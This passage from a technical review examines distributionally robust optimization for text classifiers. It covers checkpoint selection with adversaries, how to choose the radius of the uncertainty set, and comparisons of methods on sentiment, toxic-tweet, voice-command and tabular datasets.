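A developer can also start from an acceptable loss and ask how small a subpopulation a finished model can withstand. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) develops a way to estimate this minimum size, as a share of the data, and uses it as a certificate of robustness. For example, if a loss of 2 is acceptable on the toy corpus, the model withstands every subpopulation that makes up at least 16% of the text. Without the garbled text, it would withstand subpopulations of any size, so bad text can distort the certificate as much as it distorts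 training.

### Choosing a checkpoint without test data

Developers normally stop training when the average error on validation data (labelled data kept out of training) stops falling. This is the wrong rule for BiasedSST, because a checkpoint that relies less on the "so ," shortcut will usually have a higher average error.

The worst-case validation loss would be a better criterion, but it requires a new search for the worst distribution at every checkpoint. Michel and colleagues instead reuse the adversaries from training, in a procedure they call Minmax:

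1. Save the classifier and the adversary after every pass over the data. Add the frozen copy of the language model as one more adversary, which gives every text a weight of 1.
2. Compute each adversary's weights w on the validation texts, and estimate its KL divergence as the average of w log w. Reject the adversary if this exceeds log 10.
3. For each classifier, find the highest weighted validation loss under any remaining adversary.
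4. Choose the classifier for which this highest loss is lowest.

Here is an invented example with two checkpoints. The second trained adversary puts most of its weight on a few mislabelled reviews.

| Checkpoint | Loss with equal weights | Loss under adversary 1 (1.2 nats) | Loss under adversary 2 (4.5 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3.00 |

A has the lowest average loss. Minmax excludes adversary 2 and selects B, whose highest loss under the remaining adversaries is 0.70. Without the limit, it would select A because of the mislabelled reviews.

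Storing 50 classifiers and 51 adversaries takes a lot of memory. The greedy version, Greedy-Minmax, keeps only the best classifier so far and compares it with the newest one under all the adversaries seen so far. For old adversaries, it needs only their weights on the validation texts. However, it can't bring back a discarded classifier, even if that classifier would have done better under later adversaries.

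The table shows the worst-group validation accuracy of the selected checkpoint on BiasedSST, with standard deviations.

| Stopping rule | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Minmax without the KL limit | 25.2% ± 13.0 |
| Minmax with the limit | 31.3% ± 10.1 |
| Greedy-Minmax with the limit | 32.2% ± 11.2 |
| Known groups | 51.0% ± 5.0 |

Every row uses the same training runs, so the large differences between rows come from the choice of checkpoint. The greedy version did no worse than the full one, but the effect of the limit is small compared with the variation between runs. Any limit between log 5 and log 20 seemed to work, though adversaries with a high learning rate were more sensitive to the choice.

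Greedy-Minmax may perform better than it does in this table. Michel and colleagues state that the adversary's running normaliser covered 5 batches in this test, but the figures match those they report elsewhere for 10 batches. With 5 batches, Greedy-Minmax reached 44.7% and selection with known groups reached 50.4%, a much smaller gap than in the table.

Minmax has two weaknesses. It compares classifiers using only the adversaries found during training, so failures that none of them expose don't affect the choice. The weights also need not average 1. An adversary that gives every text a weight of 2 has an estimated divergence of 2 log 2, or 1.39 nats, which is within the limit. Because it doubles every loss, it could produce the highest loss for every classifier, and Minmax would then choose by average loss alone. Dividing the weights by their average would prevent this.

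### Comparing training settings

Michel and colleagues use the same rule to compare runs with different settings, pooling the adversaries from both runs. The evidence for this use is weaker. When choosing among seven settings, selection by average error gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.0%, selection by Minmax with the limit gave 35.7%, and selection using known groups gave 38.3%. The standard deviations were about 12 points, which is larger than any of the differences between these results.

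In theory, the temperature τ controls the size of P-DRO's set by setting the penalty for each nat of divergence. In their tests of single settings, though, changing τ from 0.1 to 0.001 moved worst-group accuracy only from 39.7% to 44.7%. The adversary's learning rate had a larger effect, with accuracy of 28.6% at the lowest rate, 44.7% at the middle one and 25.6% at the highest. In practice, the size of the set therefore seems to depend more on how far the adversary moves during training than on τ.

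A simpler rule, which needs neither adversaries nor group labels, is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this surprisingly effective in *Change is Hard*, where they trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including the toxicity dataset CivilComments and MultiNLI. The rule should work when a neglected group pulls down the accuracy of a whole class. It would fail on BiasedSST, where the shortcut is right on 95% of the reviews in each class, so a model that used only the shortcut would have a worst-class accuracy of 95%.

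### Group labels on validation data

Labelling the groups in a validation set takes far less work than labelling them in the training data. Michel and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to choose the checkpoint and settings for models that detect hateful or abusive language in two collections of tweets, DWMW17 (25,000 tweets) and FDCL18 (100,000). Each group combines a tweet's label with one of four varieties of English, which an automatic classifier assigned. The table shows the resulting test accuracy. Only group DRO also used group labels in training.

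| Method | DWMW17, worst group | DWMW17, average | FDCL18, worst group | FDCL18, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.2% | 69.6% | 34.1% | 78.8% |
| Topic CVaR | 52.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 79.6% |
| KL set | 49.4% | 58.5% | 43.1% | 69.5% |
| P-DRO | 63.1% | 63.1% | 47.6% | 74.8% |
| Group DRO | 74.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% | 72.4% |

On FDCL18, labelling the validation data raised the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training from 19.6% to 34.1% without any change to the training method. P-DRO reached 30.3% without the labels, so the labels improved accuracy about as much as the adversary did. Combining the two gave the best result of any method except group DRO.

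On DWMW17, the labels made no difference to average-loss training and lowered P-DRO from 69.1% to 63.1%. More information should not make the choice of model worse, so a likely reason for the drop is that some validation groups are tiny. Only 6% of these tweets are hate speech, and those are further divided among four varieties of English. If a group has 50 validation tweets and the model is right on 60% of them, the standard error is 7 points, so the choice of model depends partly on chance.

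Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much luck can contribute to the best candidate's score. They compared prompts for a fixed language model instead of trained classifiers, but the selection problem is the same. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts improved worst-group balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) by 1.9 points. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best of 36 would still have gained 2.7 points on average by chance. The test set had about 200 comments for each combination of identity and label, which is not especially small.

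The worst-group score can also understate an improvement. On toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, which had the lowest score at the start. German then had the lowest score, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov therefore also track the group that was worst at the start.

Reducing such noise to a standard error of 2 points requires 600 texts from the group when accuracy is 60%. If the group makes up 2.5% of the data, a random sample would need about 24,000 texts to include that many, so searching for texts from the rare groups is much more efficient.

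### Radii from past shifts

The radius can shrink as the training data grow if sampling error is the only concern, but not if the distribution itself shifts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the choice of radius as "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on how much risk the decision-maker accepts. Past shifts can still show how large a change is realistic, and several methods use them or close substitutes.

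When data come from several sources, the simplest estimate of the set's radius is the largest distance already observed. *Class-conditioned Domain Generalization via Wasserstein Distributional Robust Optimization* (2021) computes a central distribution of the sources, the Wasserstein barycenter, and starts with a radius equal to the distance from the barycenter to the farthest source. One unusual source can make this radius very large. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead learns a high quantile of forecast errors, then adjusts the radius to improve the resulting decisions.

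For data that drift over time, Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, assume that the distance between data of age a and the next period is at most

ρ a^η, with η between 0 and 1.

If ρ is 0.05 per month, year-old data may be up to 0.60 away from the current distribution when η = 1, but only 0.17 when η = 0.5. The method gives older observations less weight and chooses the radius and the drift parameters by how well the resulting decisions would have worked in the past. It was tested on a newsvendor problem with several products.

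*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses historical data or expert judgement to estimate how likely each feature is to change, then uses these estimates to set the radius and the penalty for changing each feature. This method would suit a table of customer data better than text, which has no fixed list of features.

Without any earlier shifts, a developer can use variation within the current data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) start with a trained model that outputs a set of possible labels, which should contain the correct one with a given probability. They look for parts of the validation data on which the model does badly, each containing at least a fixed share of the data, such as a third. They then choose an f-divergence radius large enough for the label sets to reach the intended probability on most of these parts.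 The radius makes the label sets larger but doesn't affect training. On a new test set for the image collection CIFAR-10, ordinary label sets contained the correct answer 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and the robust ones did so more often. Cauchois and colleagues still call the right level of robustness an open question.

None of these works tests its radius on text. The closest work on language models, *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), selects a radius for errors in preference feedback with stress tests on validation data. It calls this "not a deployment-time rule" and suggests using disagreement between annotators, among other things. *Distributionally Robust Classifiers in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) uses a real text shift, from IMDb film reviews to Rotten Tomatoes, but tries a range of radii instead of estimating one. Performance returned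 to the baseline level as the radius grew, which is odd because a larger set should move the model further from average-loss training.

Seegmiller and Preum measured how chatbot prompts differ by month, user group and place, so the data for a first attempt on text exist. They did not turn these differences into a radius, and the KL divergence between distributions of whole texts is too hard to estimate from samples. The divergence between group shares is much easier to estimate. A developer could sort each month's prompts into ten groups, compute the KL divergence between the shares in earlier and later months, and use a high quantile of these divergences as the radius for a set built from those groups.

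Such a radius might be far below log 10. If coding questions rise from 10% to 15% of prompts and the other groups keep their proportions, the divergence is only 0.012 nats. With 1,000 prompts per month and ten groups, two samples from the same distribution differ by about 0.009 nats on average, so the developer would need larger samples or a comparison with random splits to distinguish this shift from sampling noise. The divergence is much larger, 0.75 nats, for a new customer whose prompts are 60% coding questions. The radius therefore depends on whether the developer is preparing for monthly changes or new customers.

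## Effects of the choice of set on worst-group and average accuracy

Most of the results so far come from different datasets and models, so they don't show which uncertainty set works best. In 2022, Michel and colleagues compared eight training methods on the same two text datasets, BiasedSST and FDCL18. BiasedSST contains the film reviews in which "so ," usually marks a negative label, and FDCL18 is the larger of the two collections of tweets labelled for toxic language.

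### Tweets grouped by dialect and label

In FDCL18, 54% of the tweets are normal, 27% abusive, 14% spam and 5% hateful. A year earlier, Michel and colleagues had tested fewer methods on this dataset and on DWMW17, where 76% of the tweets are offensive, 6% hate speech and 18% neither. Toxic labels in such data are correlated with certain markers of minority dialects, and classifiers trained on the data tend to amplify this correlation.

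Each group combines one of these labels with one of the four automatically assigned varieties of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other. This gives 12 groups for DWMW17 and 16 for FDCL18. To keep the scores reliable, Michel and colleagues merged all groups with fewer than 100 test tweets into one.

The automatic dialect labels correlate highly with self-reported race, but errors in them can inflate a model's measured accuracy on its worst group. Suppose a model classifies 50% of one group's tweets correctly and 80% of another's. If a fifth of the tweets assigned to the first group actually belong to the second, the model's measured accuracy on the first group is 56%.

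### Eight methods on the same texts

The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. "Known groups" means group DRO trained on the true groups, with group labels also used to select the model. The other methods used no group labels for training or model selection. The classifier was a small recurrent network for BiasedSST and BERT for FDCL18.

| Method | BiasedSST, worst group | BiasedSST, average | FDCL18, worst group | FDCL18, average |
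|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.15 ± 0.97 | 95.09 ± 0.16 | 19.57 ± 7.00 | 81.56 ± 0.26 |
| Topic DRO | 5.18 ± 1.46 | 95.00 ± 0.10 | 16.48 ± 5.46 | 80.49 ± 0.49 |
| Chi-squared set | 4.65 ± 1.61 | 95.10 ± 0.22 | 15.70 ± 2.56 | 81.55 ± 0.23 |
| CVaR set | 24.42 ± 6.82 | 89.03 ± 3.73 | 11.19 ± 7.64 | 69.19 ± 8.28 |
| KL set | 28.11 ± 2.16 | 92.45 ± 1.55 | 17.54 ± 6.41 | 81.20 ± 0.11 |
| P-DRO | 34.98 ± 9.39 | 84.21 ± 2.11 | 30.25 ± 10.13 | 79.91 ± 1.41 |
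| RP-DRO | 50.70 ± 7.33 | 86.60 ± 2.96 | 53.52 ± 1.66 | 76.62 ± 1.43 |
| Known groups | 67.71 ± 3.03 | 77.91 ± 4.49 | 55.23 ± 3.97 | 72.43 ± 2.61 |

The 2021 paper called the topic method "Topic CVaR", and the 2022 paper corrects the name. The method lets the adversary choose any mixture of ten LDA topics, while topic CVaR caps each topic's share. These results and the 2021 results therefore do not directly test Oren and colleagues' topic CVaR.

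Topics did not help much because the set they define doesn't contain the relevant shift. On BiasedSST, even a perfect topic for reviews that begin with "so ," would be 95% negative, and the remaining reviews would be 95% positive. Predicting sentiment from "so ," would be right 95% of the time on every mixture of the two, so the adversary can't find a mixture on which this shortcut does worse. On the tweets, LDA sorts by vocabulary after removing stop words, and its topics probably have little to do with dialect. Even a topic that matched a dialect exactly would mix tweets with all four labels.

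The KL and CVaR sets helped on BiasedSST but not on FDCL18, where CVaR also lowered average accuracy by 12 points. This is probably because high losses identify the neglected groups much better on BiasedSST. Average-loss training gets about 5% of that dataset wrong, and nearly all of those mistakes are in the two rare groups. On FDCL18 it gets 18% wrong, and many of those tweets are probably ambiguous, for example on the border between abusive and hateful.

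RP-DRO did best among the methods without group labels. On BiasedSST, its lead over P-DRO was almost three times the standard error, while P-DRO's lead over the KL set was only 1.6 times the standard error and could be due to chance. On FDCL18, RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy was less than 2 points below that of the method that uses known groups, and its average accuracy was 4 points higher.

Part of RP-DRO's advantage may come from how Michel and colleagues chose the final model. For RP-DRO they compared checkpoints by error rate instead of loss, which had worked better in early tests on BiasedSST. The P-DRO figures are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so P-DRO probably did not benefit from this change.

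### Strange averages on DWMW17

On DWMW17, worst-group accuracy was 53.2% for average-loss training, 45.3% for topics, 54.1% for the KL set, 69.1% for P-DRO and 74.5% for known groups. P-DRO's 16-point gain over average-loss training does not seem to have reduced average accuracy, which was 69.7% for P-DRO and 69.4% for average-loss training.

The DWMW17 averages are not a usable measure of how much robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary tweets. A classifier that called every tweet offensive would be right about 76% of the time, more often than any of the trained models. Known groups also had an average accuracy of only 65.8%, below that of their own worst group, which is impossible if both figures cover the same groups and tweets. The discrepancy may arise because the average counts all 12 groups equally, including tiny ones that the worst-group score merges.

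### What the gains cost on average

BiasedSST shows the cost more clearly, because a model that ignores the "so ," shortcut has to judge the sentiment of every review.

The table splits each average accuracy into accuracy on the common groups, which make up 95% of the data, and accuracy on the rare ones. It assumes both rare groups have the reported worst-group accuracy. The last column gives the share of the data that the rare groups must exceed for the method to be more accurate overall than average-loss training.

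| Method | Common groups | Rare groups | Break-even share of rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 100% | 2% | |
| KL set | 96% | 28% | 14% |
| P-DRO | 87% | 35% | 29% |
| RP-DRO | 88% | 51% | 19% |
| Known groups | 78% | 68% | 25% |

If the rare groups keep their 5% share, average-loss training has the highest overall accuracy. Of these five methods, the KL set is best when the share is between 14% and about 25%, RP-DRO between about 25% and 37%, and known groups above 37%. So the method with the highest worst-group accuracy is the best choice only if the developer expects a large shift or cares about the rare groups for their own sake. In toxicity detection, concern for the rare groups is often decisive, because errors concentrated in one dialect can silence the people who write in it.

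### Simple data balancing

A developer who has group labels can also balance the groups without an adversary. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this balancing with group DRO on two text and two image datasets. The researchers tried 50 random settings per method, ran each setting five times and used group labels to select the model. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BERT on the text datasets.

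| Method | Group labels in training | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 67.6% ± 1.2 | 61.3% ± 2.0 |
| Extra weight on an early model's mistakes | No | 67.5% ± 1.9 | 67.8% ± 1.6 |
| Sample classes equally | No | 68.0% ± 1.9 | 67.5% ± 0.6 |
| Discard data until classes are equal | No | 64.9% ± 1.4 | 51.2% ± 3.0 |
| Sample groups equally | Yes | 69.6% ± 1.0 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
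| Discard data until groups are equal | Yes | 68.9% ± 0.8 | 71.8% ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0% ± 0.7 | 69.9% ± 1.2 |

On the toxic comments in CivilComments, balancing the groups did at least as well as group DRO. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without group labels in training, produced over two-thirds of group DRO's gain. FDCL18 also has very uneven classes, but Michel and colleagues did not include class balancing in their comparison. Class balancing might have achieved some of RP-DRO's gain with much less computation.

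MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO 8 points ahead of group balancing. Its three classes are already equal in size, so class balancing has no effect. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO does better because the misleading negation words help the classifier on only a small part of the data. These words occur in 7% of the examples, and balancing the groups raises this to 50%. Group DRO can lower the weight of the negation groups again once the model has learned them, which may explain its advantage.

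Shrinking all six MultiNLI groups to the size of the smallest leaves only 4% of the data, yet worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than with all of it. A pass over the reduced data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for a linear classifier that discarding data can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. The classifier in the proof depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group usually contains more of them.

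The image results also show how much the baseline matters. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, average-loss training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% in Idrissi and colleagues' tests but only 40.3% in Michel and colleagues' 2022 comparison, where RP-DRO reached 55.8%. The two baseline figures aren't directly comparable, because only Idrissi and colleagues tuned with group labels, but they differ by more than RP-DRO's gain. RP-DRO was also 33 points behind training with known groups on CelebA, so its near tie with that method on FDCL18 may be unusual.

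### Why weights may not change a large network

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect small gains. The analysis covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples and lowers the weighted loss, including group DRO and most other forms of DRO.

For example, suppose a linear regression model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets 2 and 5. Gradient steps on the first example change only the first parameter, and steps on the second example change only the second parameter. The example weights affect how fast each parameter moves, but training always ends at (2, 5, 0).

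Every gradient step changes a linear model's parameters by a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the targets, so any weighting of the training examples that brings the training error to zero leads to the same model. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of digits and a model with 784 parameters, where average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO converged to the same parameters. They also proved a similar result for very wide neural networks trained with the squared loss.

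With the usual classification loss, the parameters grow without bound, but in a linear model their direction approaches that of the largest-margin classifier, however the examples are weighted. The proof requires every weight to stay above zero, so it does not directly cover CVaR, which gives most examples a weight of zero.

A penalty on large changes to the parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data. For wide networks with the squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised average-loss training by an amount of order √ε. This agrees with results on MultiNLI, where group DRO helped much more when training stopped early.

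The theory assumes that the model is trained to convergence, and its proofs use simpler networks than those used in practice. It barely applies to pretraining, where a language model usually sees each text once and never gets close to zero loss. It is more relevant to fine-tuning, where a large model can easily fit a small labelled dataset. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that reweighting can't improve on average-loss training in such models, because the two methods produce models that are too similar.

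Early stopping avoids the theorem's assumption, but Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks of real applications where these methods still did not clearly beat training on the average loss. Since the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, they recommend more data or better pretraining. Another option is a loss that falls more slowly on confident correct answers, which lets the example weights affect the final model.

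### New phrases in spoken commands

DRO did help in *Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding* (Broscheit, Do and Gaspers, 2022), a study of voice assistants. The model reads a transcribed command, such as "add song by too poetic to my piano-ballads playlist", identifies what the user wants, and marks the words that name the artist or the playlist.

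To create a shift without altering any text, the researchers sorted the commands into 100 clusters, by what users asked for or by how they phrased it. They moved whole clusters into the test set while keeping label frequencies almost unchanged. A BERT model trained to minimize average loss scored up to 5 points lower on the test set, and new phrasings lowered its score more than new names did. This makes sense, because "please play" followed by an unknown name still shows that the name is probably an artist.

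Broscheit and colleagues tested the DRO methods in 16 scenarios on two datasets. The simplest, top-k, trains only on the k highest losses in each batch, which amounts to CVaR within the batch. It was significantly better than average-loss training in several scenarios and never significantly worse. Applying top-k within the known clusters did even better. Group DRO and topic CVaR did poorly with the same clusters, perhaps because some clusters had only about ten examples and the models overfitted to them.

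The evidence is weaker than "significantly" suggests. Broscheit and colleagues estimate that their testing procedure has an 18.5% chance of a false positive per scenario, so about 3 of the 16 scenarios could show a difference by chance. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce differences that all favour top-k.

The gains were larger when the test clusters were absent from training, although no reweighting of the training data can produce such a shift. When 2% to 3% of the training data came from the test clusters, average-loss training improved more than most of the DRO methods did. In one variant with a share above 5%, the significant gains disappeared. Using validation data with similar drift also reduced the gains. A developer who can collect even a few examples of the new phrasing may therefore not need DRO.

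It is unclear why training on the highest losses worked here and failed on FDCL18. The labels here are probably cleaner, since people disagree less about whether "too poetic" is an artist than about whether a tweet is hateful, so a high loss is more likely to come from an unusual phrase than from a doubtful label.

### Natural shifts in tables of data

The largest tests of DRO on natural shifts use tabular data rather than text. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares 22 methods across more than 86,000 configurations, training models on census and traffic data from one place or year and testing them on another.

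The DRO methods, which included CVaR, chi-squared sets and group DRO, were competitive on three of the seven main shifts and did worse on the other four. Their results also depended strongly on the settings. They improved considerably when Liu and colleagues tuned the settings on data from the target distribution, but DRO is supposed to work without such data.

One reason for the poor results is the type of shift. Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of places or years where accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. In over four-fifths of them, most of the drop came from a change in the correct answer for the same inputs. For example, a model that predicts income from Californian data lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Adding a column for English proficiency reduced the drop to about 2 points, a bigger improvement than any DRO method in the comparison achieved, though the column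 did not help in South Dakota.

Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be rarer in language tasks because a text usually contains most of what is needed to label it. This is plausible for film reviews and voice commands but less convincing for toxicity, because the text alone may not show whether a slur is reclaimed. The tabular results may therefore apply better to toxicity detection than to sentiment.

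*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues' retitled 2025 revision of this study, extended the comparison to 45 methods and found that the robust methods did no better than the standard ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk by Namkoong, one of the study's researchers, compares the worst distributions from DRO with real target states. For a model trained on Californian data, the worst distribution did not resemble the data from any target state. When the researchers trained tree-based models on the worst distribution from a KL set, accuracy on the worst of 50 target states rose, but accuracy over all the states fell a lot. This is the same trade-off as on BiasedSST, but with real shifts.

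### Newer models

The text classifiers in these comparisons are small by current standards. A more recent study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), compared 26 methods, including group DRO, on images with one or more shifts at a time. Standard data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, did best overall. A method that helped with one type of shift also tended to help with others, even if it was designed for only one. Jian and Yang's embedding perturbations behaved similarly in preference training.

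Jian and Yang, like Stacey and colleagues, used newer language models than BERT, but neither study compares the eight methods that Michel and colleagues tested. The ranking of those methods on BiasedSST and FDCL18 may therefore not hold for current language models. The underlying problem persists in larger models, since fine-tuning also made GPT-4o-mini less accurate on text from other sources.
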